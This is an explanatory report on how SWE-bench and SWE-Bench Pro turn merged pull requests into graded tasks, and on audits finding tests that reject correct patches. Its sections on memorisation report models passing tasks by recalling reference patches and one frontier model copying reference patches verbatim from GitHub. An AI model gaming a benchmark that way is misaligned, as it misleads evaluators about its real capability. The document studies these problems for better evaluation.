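# Grading coding agents against a single human commit

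## How a merged pull request becomes the reference answer

A coding agent is a language model that can search, open and edit the files in a software project, run commands, and submit a change to the code. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Most agentic coding benchmarks draw their tasks from the history of open-source projects. Each task is based on a problem that a user reported, a programmer fixed, and the project's maintainers considered closed. The benchmark restores the code as it stood before the fix, gives the agent the problem report, and scores the change the agent submits. The human fix serves as the reference answer, although a programmer could usually have solved the problem in several other ways.

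The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which has 2,294 tasks from twelve Python projects. Claude 2, the best model in the paper's main comparison, solved 1.96% of them. Human reviewers later screened a subset of 500 tasks, SWE-bench Verified, and a successor, SWE-bench Pro, has larger and more varied tasks. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) reports that the top score on the Verified leaderboard was 76.8% in September 2025. Each of these percentages is based on how many patches were graded correct, so its meaning depends on how the benchmark grades each patch.

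### Issues, commits and pull requests

A repository holds a project's files together with the history of their changes. Programmers add to that history in commits. A commit records the state of all the files at one moment, and anyone with a copy of the repository can return to that state later; the files as they then stood form a repository snapshot. A diff lists the lines that differ between two snapshots, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added one. Programmers save a diff as a patch file, and a standard tool can apply that file to another copy of the code. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* includes a sample patch for SymPy, an algebra library, which changes a single line:

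```
-         ValueError)):
+         ValueError, AttributeError)):
```

The new line adds `AttributeError` to the kinds of error that one function catches.

An issue is a ticket that reports a bug or asks for a feature. To resolve it, a programmer writes one or more commits and opens a pull request, a proposal to add those commits to the main version of the project. Maintainers review the proposal and either merge it or close it. A careful programmer also includes tests, which are short programs that run a piece of the project and compare the outcome with an expected value. The line that makes the comparison is called an assertion, and the test fails if the assertion is false.

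### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues began with all 93,139 pull requests they could collect from the twelve repositories. They chose popular projects because these tend to be better maintained and have better test coverage. They kept only pull requests that maintainers had merged, that resolved at least one issue, and that touched a test file. A script found the issues by searching each pull request's title, description and commit messages for phrases such as "fixes #24". It counted a file as a test file if the path contained a word such as "test" or "testing". This left 11,407 candidates, about one in eight.

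The script then used the same file-path rule to split each pull request in two. Changes to test files became the test patch, and all other changes became the reference patch, which many papers call the gold, golden or oracle patch. For the task description, the script joined the titles and texts of the linked issues and added any comments posted before the pull request's first commit. It left out later comments because they might have given the solution away.

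In the last stage, the team installed each candidate's project as it was just before the pull request, applied the test patch and ran the test files it touched. They then applied the reference patch and ran the same files again. About half of the candidates dropped out because one of these steps failed. For the rest, the team compared the two logs to see which test results the reference patch had changed. A fail-to-pass test fails in the first run and passes in the second. A pass-to-pass test passes in both and is used to check for regressions, where a patch breaks something that used to work. The team discarded candidates with no fail-to-pass tests, since their test files could not be used to distinguish the fixed code from the broken code.

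Some pull requests introduce a new helper function and include tests that call it directly. An agent that solves the problem without the helper, or gives it another name, will fail those tests, and the issue text rarely mentions the name. The team therefore also discarded every candidate whose first log contained an `ImportError` or an `AttributeError`, which Python typically raises when code refers to a name that does not exist. So the designers knew from the start that a test can depend on an arbitrary choice in the reference patch. Their filter addresses invented names, but it cannot detect a test that calls an existing function and compares the result with a value that the pull request's author happened to pick.

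The 2,294 remaining tasks make up 2.5% of the original collection. Django, a web framework, supplies 850 of them, more than a third, while the smaller framework Flask supplies 11. The selection favours pull requests whose authors wrote tests for them, and those authors could look at their own solution while writing the tests.

### What the agent sees and what stays hidden

The agent gets two things, the issue text and the snapshot. Everything else about the task stays with the grader.

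| Part of the task | Origin | Visible to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text | linked issues, with comments from before the first commit | yes |
| Repository snapshot | the commit on which the pull request builds | yes |
| Reference patch | the pull request's changes outside test files | no |
| Test patch | the pull request's changes to test files | no |
| Lists of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests | the two test runs during construction | no |

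The specification is everything the agent is told about what to do. In SWE-bench, it is only the issue text. Jimenez and colleagues also stored early comments from the pull request's discussion as possible hints, but did not use them in their experiments. Some later benchmarks add written requirements and the names of the functions the tests call.

The average issue is 195 words long. The average codebase has about 3,000 non-test files containing 438,000 lines, and the average reference patch changes 32.8 lines across 1.7 files. The typical task is smaller, since the median patch changes about 15 lines in one function. An issue that short seldom specifies every choice in the patch, so a model may arrive at a solution that differs from the human one. Jimenez and colleagues listed this freedom among the benchmark's features.

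### How the grader reaches a verdict

An agent's submission is a candidate patch: a diff, stored with the task's identifier and the model's name. To grade it, the harness (the program that runs the evaluation) does the following:

1. It restores the snapshot in a clean environment with the right versions of the project's dependencies.
2. It applies the candidate patch to the code.
3. It applies the test patch, which puts the pull request's tests in place.
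4. It runs the test files that the test patch touches.
5. It reads the log of the run, extracts a status for each test, and looks up the tests on the two lists.

The 2023 harness applied the test patch before the candidate patch. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*, the current harness applies the candidate patch first and then runs the tests. A patch that will not apply cannot succeed under either version, though the 2023 harness first tried to repair it by trimming context lines and recalculating line numbers.

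Write *p* for the candidate patch, *F* for the set of fail-to-pass tests and *P* for the set of pass-to-pass tests. The rule is then:

```
resolved(p) = 1   if every test in F and every test in P passes with p applied
resolved(p) = 0   otherwise
```

A benchmark score is the percentage of tasks with resolved = 1. A patch that passes eight of nine fail-to-pass tests receives 0, the same as an empty patch. The grading code in SWE-bench's *Harness API* assigns a "partial" status to patches that pass some of the fail-to-pass tests and break nothing, but only the full status sets the resolved flag.

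The grading code counts a skipped fail-to-pass test as a failure, because otherwise a patch could succeed by causing the tests to skip. It does not count a skipped pass-to-pass test as a regression. It also compares the log with the exit status of the test command, since a patch could print its own lines reporting that tests had passed. These precautions help the code read the log correctly, but they don't establish whether the tests are the right ones.

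Tasks have a mean of 9.1 fail-to-pass tests, but 60% have exactly one, so for most tasks the judgment that a patch fixes the issue depends on a single test. The median task also has 51 pass-to-pass tests, which check for regressions. These tests come from the test files in the pull request, so grading misses any regression that only other test files would reveal.

The grader never compares the candidate patch with the reference patch. The function that produces the verdict takes the candidate patch, the test log and the two lists of tests, and it would work unchanged if the reference patch were deleted from the dataset. The human solution influences the verdict indirectly, through the tests and the two lists. Its author usually wrote the tests, or at least submitted them in the same pull request. The lists record how the code behaved with the reference patch applied, so the reference passes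 by construction. A candidate patch can differ from it in every line and still count as resolved, provided that it behaves the same way in the cases the tests cover.

### A worked example: django-16667

The identifier joins the name of the project to the number of the pull request. The task concerns `SelectDateWidget`, a form element in Django that shows a date as three menus for year, month and day. Slak, in *SelectDateWidget can crash with OverflowError*, reported that any visitor could crash a page containing this widget by typing an absurd year, such as 1234567821345678, into the web address. The widget converts the three inputs to integers and builds a date from them. For an ordinary impossible date, such as 31 February, Python raises a `ValueError`, and the widget already had a handler for that error:

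```python
except ValueError:
    return "%s-%s-%s" % (y or 0, m or 0, d or 0)
```

The handler joins the raw inputs with hyphens instead of building a date. A number too large for Python's date type raises a different error, `OverflowError`, which the code did not catch. Slak supplied the diagnosis, the error trace and code to reproduce the crash, but did not specify what the widget should return for such an input.

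Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, examined the patches that fifteen systems on the Verified leaderboard had submitted for this task. Thirteen of the fifteen widened the existing handler so that it caught both errors:

```diff
-except ValueError:
+except (ValueError, OverflowError):
```

The return line beneath stays as it was, so an oversized year now gets the same hyphenated fallback as 31 February. Nine of those thirteen touched no other file. The reference patch leaves the old handler alone and adds another one beneath it, still present in Debian's *widgets.py*, a copy of a later Django release:

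```diff
+except OverflowError:
+    return "0-0-0"
```

Both changes stop the crash. However, the test patch adds a case to an existing test of the widget. The new case gives the widget a year one larger than `sys.maxsize` (the largest integer Python uses for sizes and positions), with month 12 and day 1, and asserts that the result equals `"0-0-0"`. With the handler widened, the widget returns `"9223372036854775808-12-1"`, so one fail-to-pass test fails and resolved = 0. The two systems that took another approach did not produce the expected string either, so none of the fifteen resolved the task.

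Going by the code in Debian's copy, a visitor to the form sees three menus with nothing selected, whichever string the function returns. Neither string is a valid date, so the form should refuse both. When Django displays the form again, the widget reads the string back with a pattern that accepts either a four-digit year or a single zero. `"0-0-0"` fits the pattern, and the code turns its zeros into blanks, while the long string does not fit, so the code leaves year, month and day empty. There is still a reason to prefer the merged version, which keeps an enormous number from being passed any further through the program. But an agent given only the issue text could not have known that the maintainers' version returned three zeros, and it had a good reason to reuse the fallback that the function already applied to other bad dates.

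A test like this one is overspecified, meaning that it enforces a detail the specification leaves open, so it can reject a correct patch. The filter for invented names could not have removed the task, because the function under test existed before the pull request and an unpatched run fails with the `OverflowError` that Slak had reported.

### Why program repair separated "plausible" from "correct"

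The opposite problem, a wrong patch that passes, has a longer history. Before language models, researchers in automated program repair built tools that fix bugs without a programmer. With "generate-and-validate" tools, the user supplies a program and a set of tests, at least one of which exposes the bug. The tool tries small edits and accepts one if all the tests pass. GenProg, the most prominent of these tools, had a published record of repairing 55 of 105 defects in large C programs.

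In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the archived patches of GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE. They applied each patch, recompiled the program and checked its output on every input in the test suite. They called a patch plausible if all the outputs were right. They then studied each plausible patch in context to decide whether it was correct, meaning that it repaired the defect.

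| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible patches equivalent to a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

GenProg's five correct patches covered two of the 105 defects. Most of the archived patches failed the tests they had supposedly passed, and Qi and colleagues traced this to faults in the test scripts. Of the 78 scripts for libtiff, an image library, 73 checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, regardless of the image it produced. For PHP, the harness ran the test script with the patched interpreter, so a patch that broke the interpreter badly enough to crash the script could count as a success.

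The plausible patches failed for another reason. Often only one test in the suite used the faulty feature, so a patch could pass the whole suite by deleting the feature's code. One such patch to libtiff deleted a faulty overflow check and brought back a security hole through which an attacker could run code remotely. To demonstrate the problem, Qi and colleagues wrote a tool called Kali that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, at least as many as any of the three earlier tools. They also repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again. After a second round of new tests, GenProg produced no patches.

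A patch is called plausible if it passes the tests used to judge it, whether or not it is correct. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that plausibility depends on the test suite, since a broader suite may reject a patch that a narrower one accepted. Every patch marked resolved on SWE-bench is plausible in this sense, but that verdict doesn't establish whether the patch is correct.

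The comparison with GenProg is limited because SWE-bench withholds the tests that guided the older tools. Martinez and Franch regard this as closer to a developer's real situation, in which a new bug report arrives with no test attached. An agent that cannot run the hidden tests cannot search for an edit that merely satisfies them, which rules out the most direct way of producing the patches that Qi and colleagues found. Withholding the tests also hides the only place an agent could have found `"0-0-0"`, whereas one of the older tools would have had that assertion in its test suite from the start.

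Judging correctness was also easier in 2015. Qi and colleagues said the right behaviour was clear for the defects in their audit, while granting that in general it may be hard to determine or not even well defined. It is often unclear when a user writes an issue asking for a crash fix or a new option.

### Three kinds of grading and two kinds of error

The standard way to grade a candidate patch is to run the pull request's tests, but there are two other methods. Reference similarity is any score of how closely the candidate patch resembles the reference patch in text, structure or the location of its edits. It requires only the two diffs, not a working environment. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one task. A judge, usually a language model, marks each criterion as met or unmet for each patch.

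Any grader that must answer yes or no can fail a correct patch, which is a false rejection, or pass an incorrect one, which is a false acceptance. In test-based grading, overspecified tests cause false rejections. Weak tests cause false acceptances because they miss part of the required behaviour, as the suites that accepted GenProg's deletions did. Many patches also fit neither answer well. A partial fix meets only some of the task's requirements. An extra change is an edit that the task did not call for, and it can appear in an otherwise correct patch.

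Under the resolved rule, a patch must pass every test on the lists, so adding a test can change a patch's score only from 1 to 0. New tests will catch some wrong patches that the old ones missed, but any new test that encodes a detail of the reference patch will also fail some correct patches. In their audit of repair studies, Wu and colleagues found that additional tests exposed missed faults but also rejected valid alternatives. Removing or loosening tests has the reverse effect, so a benchmark designer cannot expect to reduce both errors just by changing the number of tests.

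## Correct solutions that the tests reject

Programmers write tests for a pull request to confirm that one change works. Reviewers don't need those tests to accept other correct changes, so a case like django-16667, whose tests require the string `"0-0-0"`, is unsurprising. Since 2024, auditors have searched SWE-bench and benchmarks derived from it for such tests. Their estimates of the share of faulty tasks range from 5% to more than 60%, largely because they examined different tasks and counted different faults.

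### How a test comes to depend on one solution

Task pylint-4551 comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wanted its diagram generator to read type hints, so that a parameter declared as a string would appear as one in the diagram. The pull request did this with a new helper function, `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions but a test file imports by name. If a patch reads type hints correctly through some other function, the import fails, and so does every test in the file. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many valid solutions fail this way. SWE-bench's filter for invented names did not catch this task.

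Tests can also reject correct solutions by requiring exact wording. In scikit-learn-14520, a user noticed that a text-processing class ignores its `copy` argument and asked whether they had missed something. The maintainers decided to deprecate the argument, so the test requires a deprecation warning, which the issue never requests, and compares it with a message they settled on while discussing the pull request. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the task as nearly impossible for an agent given only the issue. In astropy-13033, from an astronomy library, the reporter did request an exception that would tell the user which required columns were missing, but the test accepts only one exact sentence, including the brackets around the column names.

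A test can also reject a correct solution because it checks an internal value instead of the output users see. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, describe django-11790, where a login form had stopped limiting the length of the username in the web page. The test checks an internal attribute and requires the integer 255. Some agents stored the string `'255'`, as Django's own text field does, which produces the same web page but fails the test. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) includes a similar case from a Microsoft Azure tool whose help text omitted one option. The reference patch changed `usage()` to return the help text instead of printing it, and the test searches the returned string. When a model added the missing option to the printed text, its solution scored zero even though the help output was correct.

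Other tests cover work that the issue never describes. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p, and in sympy-18199 a user reported that it misses the root 0 when p divides a. The pull request fixed that and two other issues with the same function, and added support for composite moduli. Its tests cover all three issues, but the task description mentions only the missing root. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

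Wang, Xu and He (2026, *PAIChecker*) searched all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for such mismatches, reading the discussion around each pull request as well as the code, and reported 68 misaligned tasks, or 13.6%. In twelve of these, the pull request resolved several issues but the task specified only one. In another eighteen, the reporter or the maintainers had supplied missing details or changed the requirements in later discussion, which the agent does not see. In thirty, the largest group, the pull request itself introduced a bug or left the fix incomplete. Tests written for a defective change may reject correct patches or accept wrong ones, so the 13.6% does not count only false rejections.

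The most detailed breakdown of causes comes from *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which examined SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 training tasks built in much the same way as SWE-bench. Two language models checked each assertion in the fail-to-pass tests. When either model flagged an assertion as suspect, coding agents wrote an alternative patch that followed the issue but differed from the reference patch in the suspect detail, then ran the tests on it. The team recorded an error only if the tests rejected a patch that a model classed as a reasonable reading of the issue. Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 1,091 (55%) had at least one such assertion. About half of these cases involved behaviour the issue did not request. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth, and some tasks had several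 causes.

### Passing by remembering the answer

An agent can still pass an overspecified test by guessing the required detail, inferring it from similar code in the repository, or remembering it. The repositories behind SWE-bench are public and popular, so a model's training data probably includes later versions of them, along with the reference patches and the release notes that announced them.

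In django-14725, the tests require a new `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved the task. Its written reasoning included a reference to an `edit_only` parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and a note that the code in front of it might predate the change. Django introduced the parameter in version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, including this one, that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark, more than the 6.0-point rise in the best published score over the preceding six months.

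OpenAI tested how much three models remembered about each Verified task by having GPT-5 question them for up to fifteen turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the reference patch or specific wording from the task description. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a regular expression and its line numbers when given little more than a task's identifier. OpenAI also reports that models which had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, though this correlation doesn't show that seeing the problem was the cause. A model might guess a name as natural as `edit_only`, but the written reasoning in this case leaves little doubt that the model remembered it.

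With overspecified tests, two equally skilled agents can receive different scores because one remembers more of the project's history. Training can make this worse. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task several times and training strengthens whatever the successful attempts did. Zhang and colleagues examined one group of eight attempts at a task from pandas, a data analysis library. The issue asked for a deprecation warning without specifying the wording, but the test required the maintainers' exact sentence. All eight attempts added a warning. Two reproduced the maintainers' sentence and passed, while four others failed only that test, so the training rewarded recall of a sentence. Models that Zhang and colleagues trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on unseen Verified tasks, and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, than models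 trained on the same number of original tasks of matched difficulty.

### Human screening, and what got through it

In 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team tried to remove unfair tasks from the benchmark. Three developers from a group of 93 reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Each developer rated, from 0 to 3, how underspecified the issue was and how far the fail-to-pass tests would exclude valid solutions. Ratings of 2 and 3 counted as severe, and OpenAI used the highest of the three ratings, so one developer could remove a task.

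By that rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an underspecified issue and 61.1% had tests that might fail a valid solution. Including other problems, the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. From the remainder, the team took as many as possible of the tasks that developers expected to need more than an hour, then drew others at random to reach the 500 that make up SWE-bench Verified. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set and 16% on the original. Scores also rose among tasks with the same difficulty rating, so the increase did not come only from keeping easier tasks.

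In February 2026, OpenAI returned to the tasks that models still failed. It ran its o3 model 64 times on every Verified task and selected the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one independently, and a further team checked every problem they raised. The verdict was that 59.4% of the 138 had material faults in the tests or the description:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
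|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests: enforce a particular implementation (pylint-4551) | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests: check functionality the issue does not describe (sympy-18199) | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The percentage describes hard tasks and is a poor estimate for the whole benchmark. Eighty-two tasks are 16.4% of the 500 in Verified, and the 75 with narrow or wide tests are 15%. If one accepts the engineers' judgments, both figures are minimums, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Some of those probably have overspecified tests too, since a model can solve a task every time by always making the choice that the tests happen to require.

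If the 82 tasks were impossible to solve without memorized solutions, the highest score without memorization would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, and the model may have solved some of those tasks from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting results on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

### Telling the agent what the tests require

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) had already addressed overspecified tests by adding the details they check to the task specification. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, 731 of them public, and uses each project's own tests. Each task has a rewritten problem statement and a list of requirements that people wrote while consulting the tests. If a test checks for an exact error message in a log, a requirement gives that message. If the tests call new classes or functions, an interface field names them, so the pylint task would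 have told the agent to write a function called `get_annotation`. Reviewers also dropped tests that were irrelevant to the task or too broad.

One published task is to add Google Books as a fallback source in Open Library, an online catalogue. The problem statement describes the aim, and the requirements add details that no agent could have guessed in full: the function name `stage_from_google_books`, the exact form of a web address, and ten fields that the program must extract from each record.

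When Deng and colleagues removed the additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions. That probably explains a large part of it. But the requirements also break a vague request into steps, which would help an agent under any grader, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

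The additions also change what the benchmark measures, because an agent that receives names, formats and edge cases has fewer design decisions to make. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, reports on Claude's audit of 100 random Pro tasks and criticizes "requirements inflation", meaning requirements that describe details of the reference patch which no test checks. The post also describes a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, whose original programmers implemented "is not one of" so that it behaved like "is one of". The tests contain the same mistake, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails them. An extra requirement would help only by telling the agent to write the bug.

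*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, audits the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents with access to the code then investigated each of these repeatedly, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarized the two estimates as about 30% and withdrew the recommendation it had made in February.

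"Broken" here includes tasks with strict tests, missing requirements or misleading prompts, which might fail a correct solution, and tasks with low-coverage tests, which let incomplete patches pass. The engineers classified low coverage as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent pipeline did so for 4.1%. Excluding those tasks leaves 24.7% for the engineers and 23.3% for the pipeline. The two reviews therefore gave similar estimates of how many tasks might fail a correct solution, and most of the gap between their headline figures comes from low-coverage tests.

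By then, frontier models had solved 80.3% of the same public tasks, leaving 19.7% unsolved. At least 23% of the tasks had faults of the first kind, so models must have passed some of the faulty ones. Some did so by looking up the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that one frontier model had copied reference patches verbatim from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of them.

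### Repairing the test or repairing the instruction

Two groups then set out to repair the public tasks. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a revision by Zheng, Shang and colleagues, started from tasks that users and auditors had already reported as faulty. Aggarwal and Hu count 119 such tasks, of which the revision changed 102. In 75 of these, a narrow test enforced a string, type, ordering or boundary case that the task did not specify. The team checked its changes with trial runs by models. It also blocked code-hosting websites and hid leftover test files. After that, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes.

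Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 tasks and never altered a hidden test to fit an instruction. If a test checked behaviour that the reference patch adds, they required the instruction to state that behaviour but not how to implement it. They discarded tasks whose tests depended on how the reference patch was written, because stating that detail would have given the solution away. Twenty-three engineers worked on the flagged tasks for 404 hours. Before they accepted a revised instruction, another engineer who was new to the task and had no access to the human fix had to write a solution from the text alone that passed the hidden tests.

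One repaired task concerns Vuls, a security scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. The instruction described what to do when an application's name could not be read, and agents followed it by reporting the folder name, `Sample.app`. The test required `Sample`, because the reference patch removes the `.app` ending. No agent setup had passed the original task, but after the engineers added the missing detail to the instruction, all five systems they tried passed.

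Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks, leaving a revised set of 642, of which Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4%. The 480 include 228 tasks where the only specific change was to the grading setup or to facts about the environment, so 66% is not a rate of overspecification. In 141 tasks, the tests had unstated requirements, and in another 15 the instructions and tests contradicted each other. Together, these 156 tasks make up 21% of the public set, not far below the 23% to 25% that remains from OpenAI's audit.

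### Two model judges and a four-point scale

These audits took many hours of engineers' time. Aggarwal and Hu wanted to know whether language models could find overspecified tests cheaply, and how often the models would be wrong. They start from a thought experiment. Several competent developers know the repository and have read the specification, but have seen neither the tests nor the reference patch. Each writes a correct fix. Would every one of those fixes pass the fail-to-pass tests? A judge answers on a scale that Aggarwal and Hu call the Spec-Test Coverage Gap:

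| Score | What the fail-to-pass tests check | Would every reasonable fix pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The behaviour in the specification, almost word for word | yes |
| 2 | That behaviour and what a careful reader would infer from it | yes |
| 3 | One visible choice among several valid ones, such as an exact message or an order | no |
| 4 | How the author wrote the fix, such as a private function, an internal state or an unmentioned name | no |

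The two judges are Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each receives the specification and the test patch but not the repository or the reference patch. Each judge lists what the tests require and decides which requirements the specification or ordinary convention settles. For each remaining requirement, it tries to describe a reasonable fix that would fail the tests. The lower of the two scores counts, so a task is flagged only if both judges give it a 3 or a 4.

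Aggarwal and Hu measured accuracy on tasks already known to be overspecified or sound. The overspecified tasks were those that all three developers had rated unfair in the 2024 screening, plus the 75 Pro tasks with narrow tests that SWE-Bench Pro Verified had repaired. The sound tasks were Verified tasks that all three developers had approved and that at least 90% of the top 30 submissions had solved, using patches that differed from one another. Aggarwal and Hu tuned the prompt on some of these tasks and tested it once on the rest. The judges flagged 100 of 112 overspecified tasks (89%) and 4 of 94 sound ones (4%).

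Those rates apply to clear cases. Nobody measured the judges on borderline tasks, where reviewers would disagree. The judges found 97% of the overspecified tasks among those left out of Verified, but 78% of those in Pro. Pro's specifications are longer, so the missing detail is harder to notice. No Pro tasks were known to be sound, so the rate of false flags on Pro is unknown.

Across the full benchmarks, the judges flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35%). Pro's added requirements evidently did not solve the problem. Its tasks are larger, and their tests have more details to get wrong. On average, the top 30 Verified submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The developers also estimated that flagged tasks take longer, but a gap of more than 50 percentage points remains among tasks with the same time estimate.

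### What the loosened tests let through

A low success rate does not show that the failed patches were correct, so Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests and graded old patches again. From the top 30 submissions, they collected every patch that had failed a flagged task's fail-to-pass tests without breaking any pass-to-pass test, which gave 2,186 patches on 108 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 then edited each task's tests, with instructions to relax only what the specification leaves open. The new tests had to fail on the unfixed code, pass with the reference patch, and still accept patches that had passed before. The model produced valid edits for 93 tasks and declined to edit the other 15, on the ground that their tests matched the specification. Of the 2,186 failed patches, 1,331 (61%) now passed.

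Loosening even a fair test lets more patches pass, so Aggarwal and Hu ran the same procedure on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. This time they told the model to loosen one requirement even though reviewers had found the tests sound. Of the 417 patches that had failed the original tests, 120 (29%) passed the loosened ones. The difference between 61% and 29% is 32 percentage points, with a wide 95% confidence interval (14 to 50 points) because patches for the same task tend to pass or fail together.

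Subtracting 29 from 61 does not show how many patches were correct, because five tasks produced 96 of the 120 control passes. On the other 74 tasks, only 8% of patches passed. Aggarwal and Hu read a few patches from each of the five. In four of those tasks, the patches they read fixed the case in the issue but missed a related case that the removed requirement had covered, so the original tests had correctly failed them. The control therefore shows that loosening a sound test can let many wrong patches through on a few tasks, but not how often this happened on the flagged tasks.

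Individual cases show how hard that rate would be to establish. In pylint-4661, a user asked Pylint to stop storing data in its own folder in the home directory and to follow a common standard, which puts such data under `~/.local/share`. The test requires the cache directory instead. None of the top 30 submissions passed it, and all 30 passed the loosened test. A patch that uses the location named in the issue is surely right, but the loosened test accepts almost any path containing "pylint", including one in a folder for temporary files, which would be wrong. In django-12308, a user wanted stored JSON data to appear as valid JSON on an administration page and suggested a method to call. The reference patch also handles values that cannot be converted to JSON, and a test checks one such value. Patches that follow the user's suggestion crash on it. The loosened test drops this check, and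 all 20 failed patches pass. The value could never have been saved in that field, so the check may be unfair, but a maintainer could reasonably prefer a page that does not crash.

Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat the 61% as an upper limit. Counting every newly passing patch as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks to each of the top 30 submissions and change the rank of 28 of them. They also tried a version in which the model did not see the judges' findings and could leave any test unchanged. The model changed none of the 79 control tasks, and 49% of the previously failed patches on flagged tasks passed after its edits. This is somewhat stronger evidence for the flags, but the model was also one of the judges and may have repeated its earlier judgment.

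In nearly every repair, Zhang and colleagues left the tests alone and added the missing requirement to the issue. The model they were training then passed the repaired tasks 2.1 more times in eight attempts, on average, while its average on remeasured, unchanged tasks stayed the same. Adding one sentence raised one task from zero passes to seven. Weaker tests cannot explain these gains, but only 184 of 588 attempted repairs met the team's conditions, and an added requirement can also simply make a task easier.

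Tests added to catch wrong patches can also reject correct ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added such tests to Verified, and on 53 of the 500 tasks it had to revise or remove new assertions that only the reference patch satisfied.

### Why the estimates differ

The lowest estimate, also one of the earliest, comes from *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. Brand and Denain found 85 Verified tasks that none of the top five submissions at the time had solved. They inspected 40 of these and judged 14 invalid because of unclear issues or overly restrictive tests. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark. Extending it to tasks that only one or two submissions solved gives 10%, and a more lenient standard would bring the total nearer 5%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page describing its own evaluations,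 repeats the range of 5% to 10%.

| Study | Tasks examined | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 1,699 from SWE-bench | one of three developers rates the tests unfair | 61.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2,001 from SWE-Gym | the tests reject an alternative patch that a model judged reasonable | 55% |
| Brand and Denain | 40 unsolved Verified tasks | unclear issue or restrictive tests | 35%; 5–10% of all 500 by extrapolation |
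| Wang and colleagues | all 500 Verified tasks | issue and pull request do not match | 13.6% |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 hard Verified tasks | material fault in tests or description | 59.4%; at least 16% of all 500 |
| Aggarwal and Hu | all 500 Verified tasks | some reasonable fix would fail | 23% |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 731 public Pro tasks | broken in either direction | 27.4% and 34.1% |
| Dan and colleagues | 731 public Pro tasks | unstated requirement or contradiction | 21% |
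| Aggarwal and Hu | 731 public Pro tasks | some reasonable fix would fail | 35% |

Much of the spread disappears when the task populations are separated. The two figures above 50% that do not come from hard tasks describe collections that nobody had screened for fairness. They are close even though a single developer's doubt was enough to flag a task in one, while the other required an executed patch. The 59.4% comes from tasks chosen because a model kept failing them, and faults are more common among such tasks. In a sample from SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues found tests that reject correct patches in 74% of the tasks their model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. Faults in tasks that models do solve somewhat weaken Brand and Denain's extrapolation, which assumes there are none among tasks that three or more of the five submissions solved. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 5% of even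 the tasks that nearly every top submission solves.

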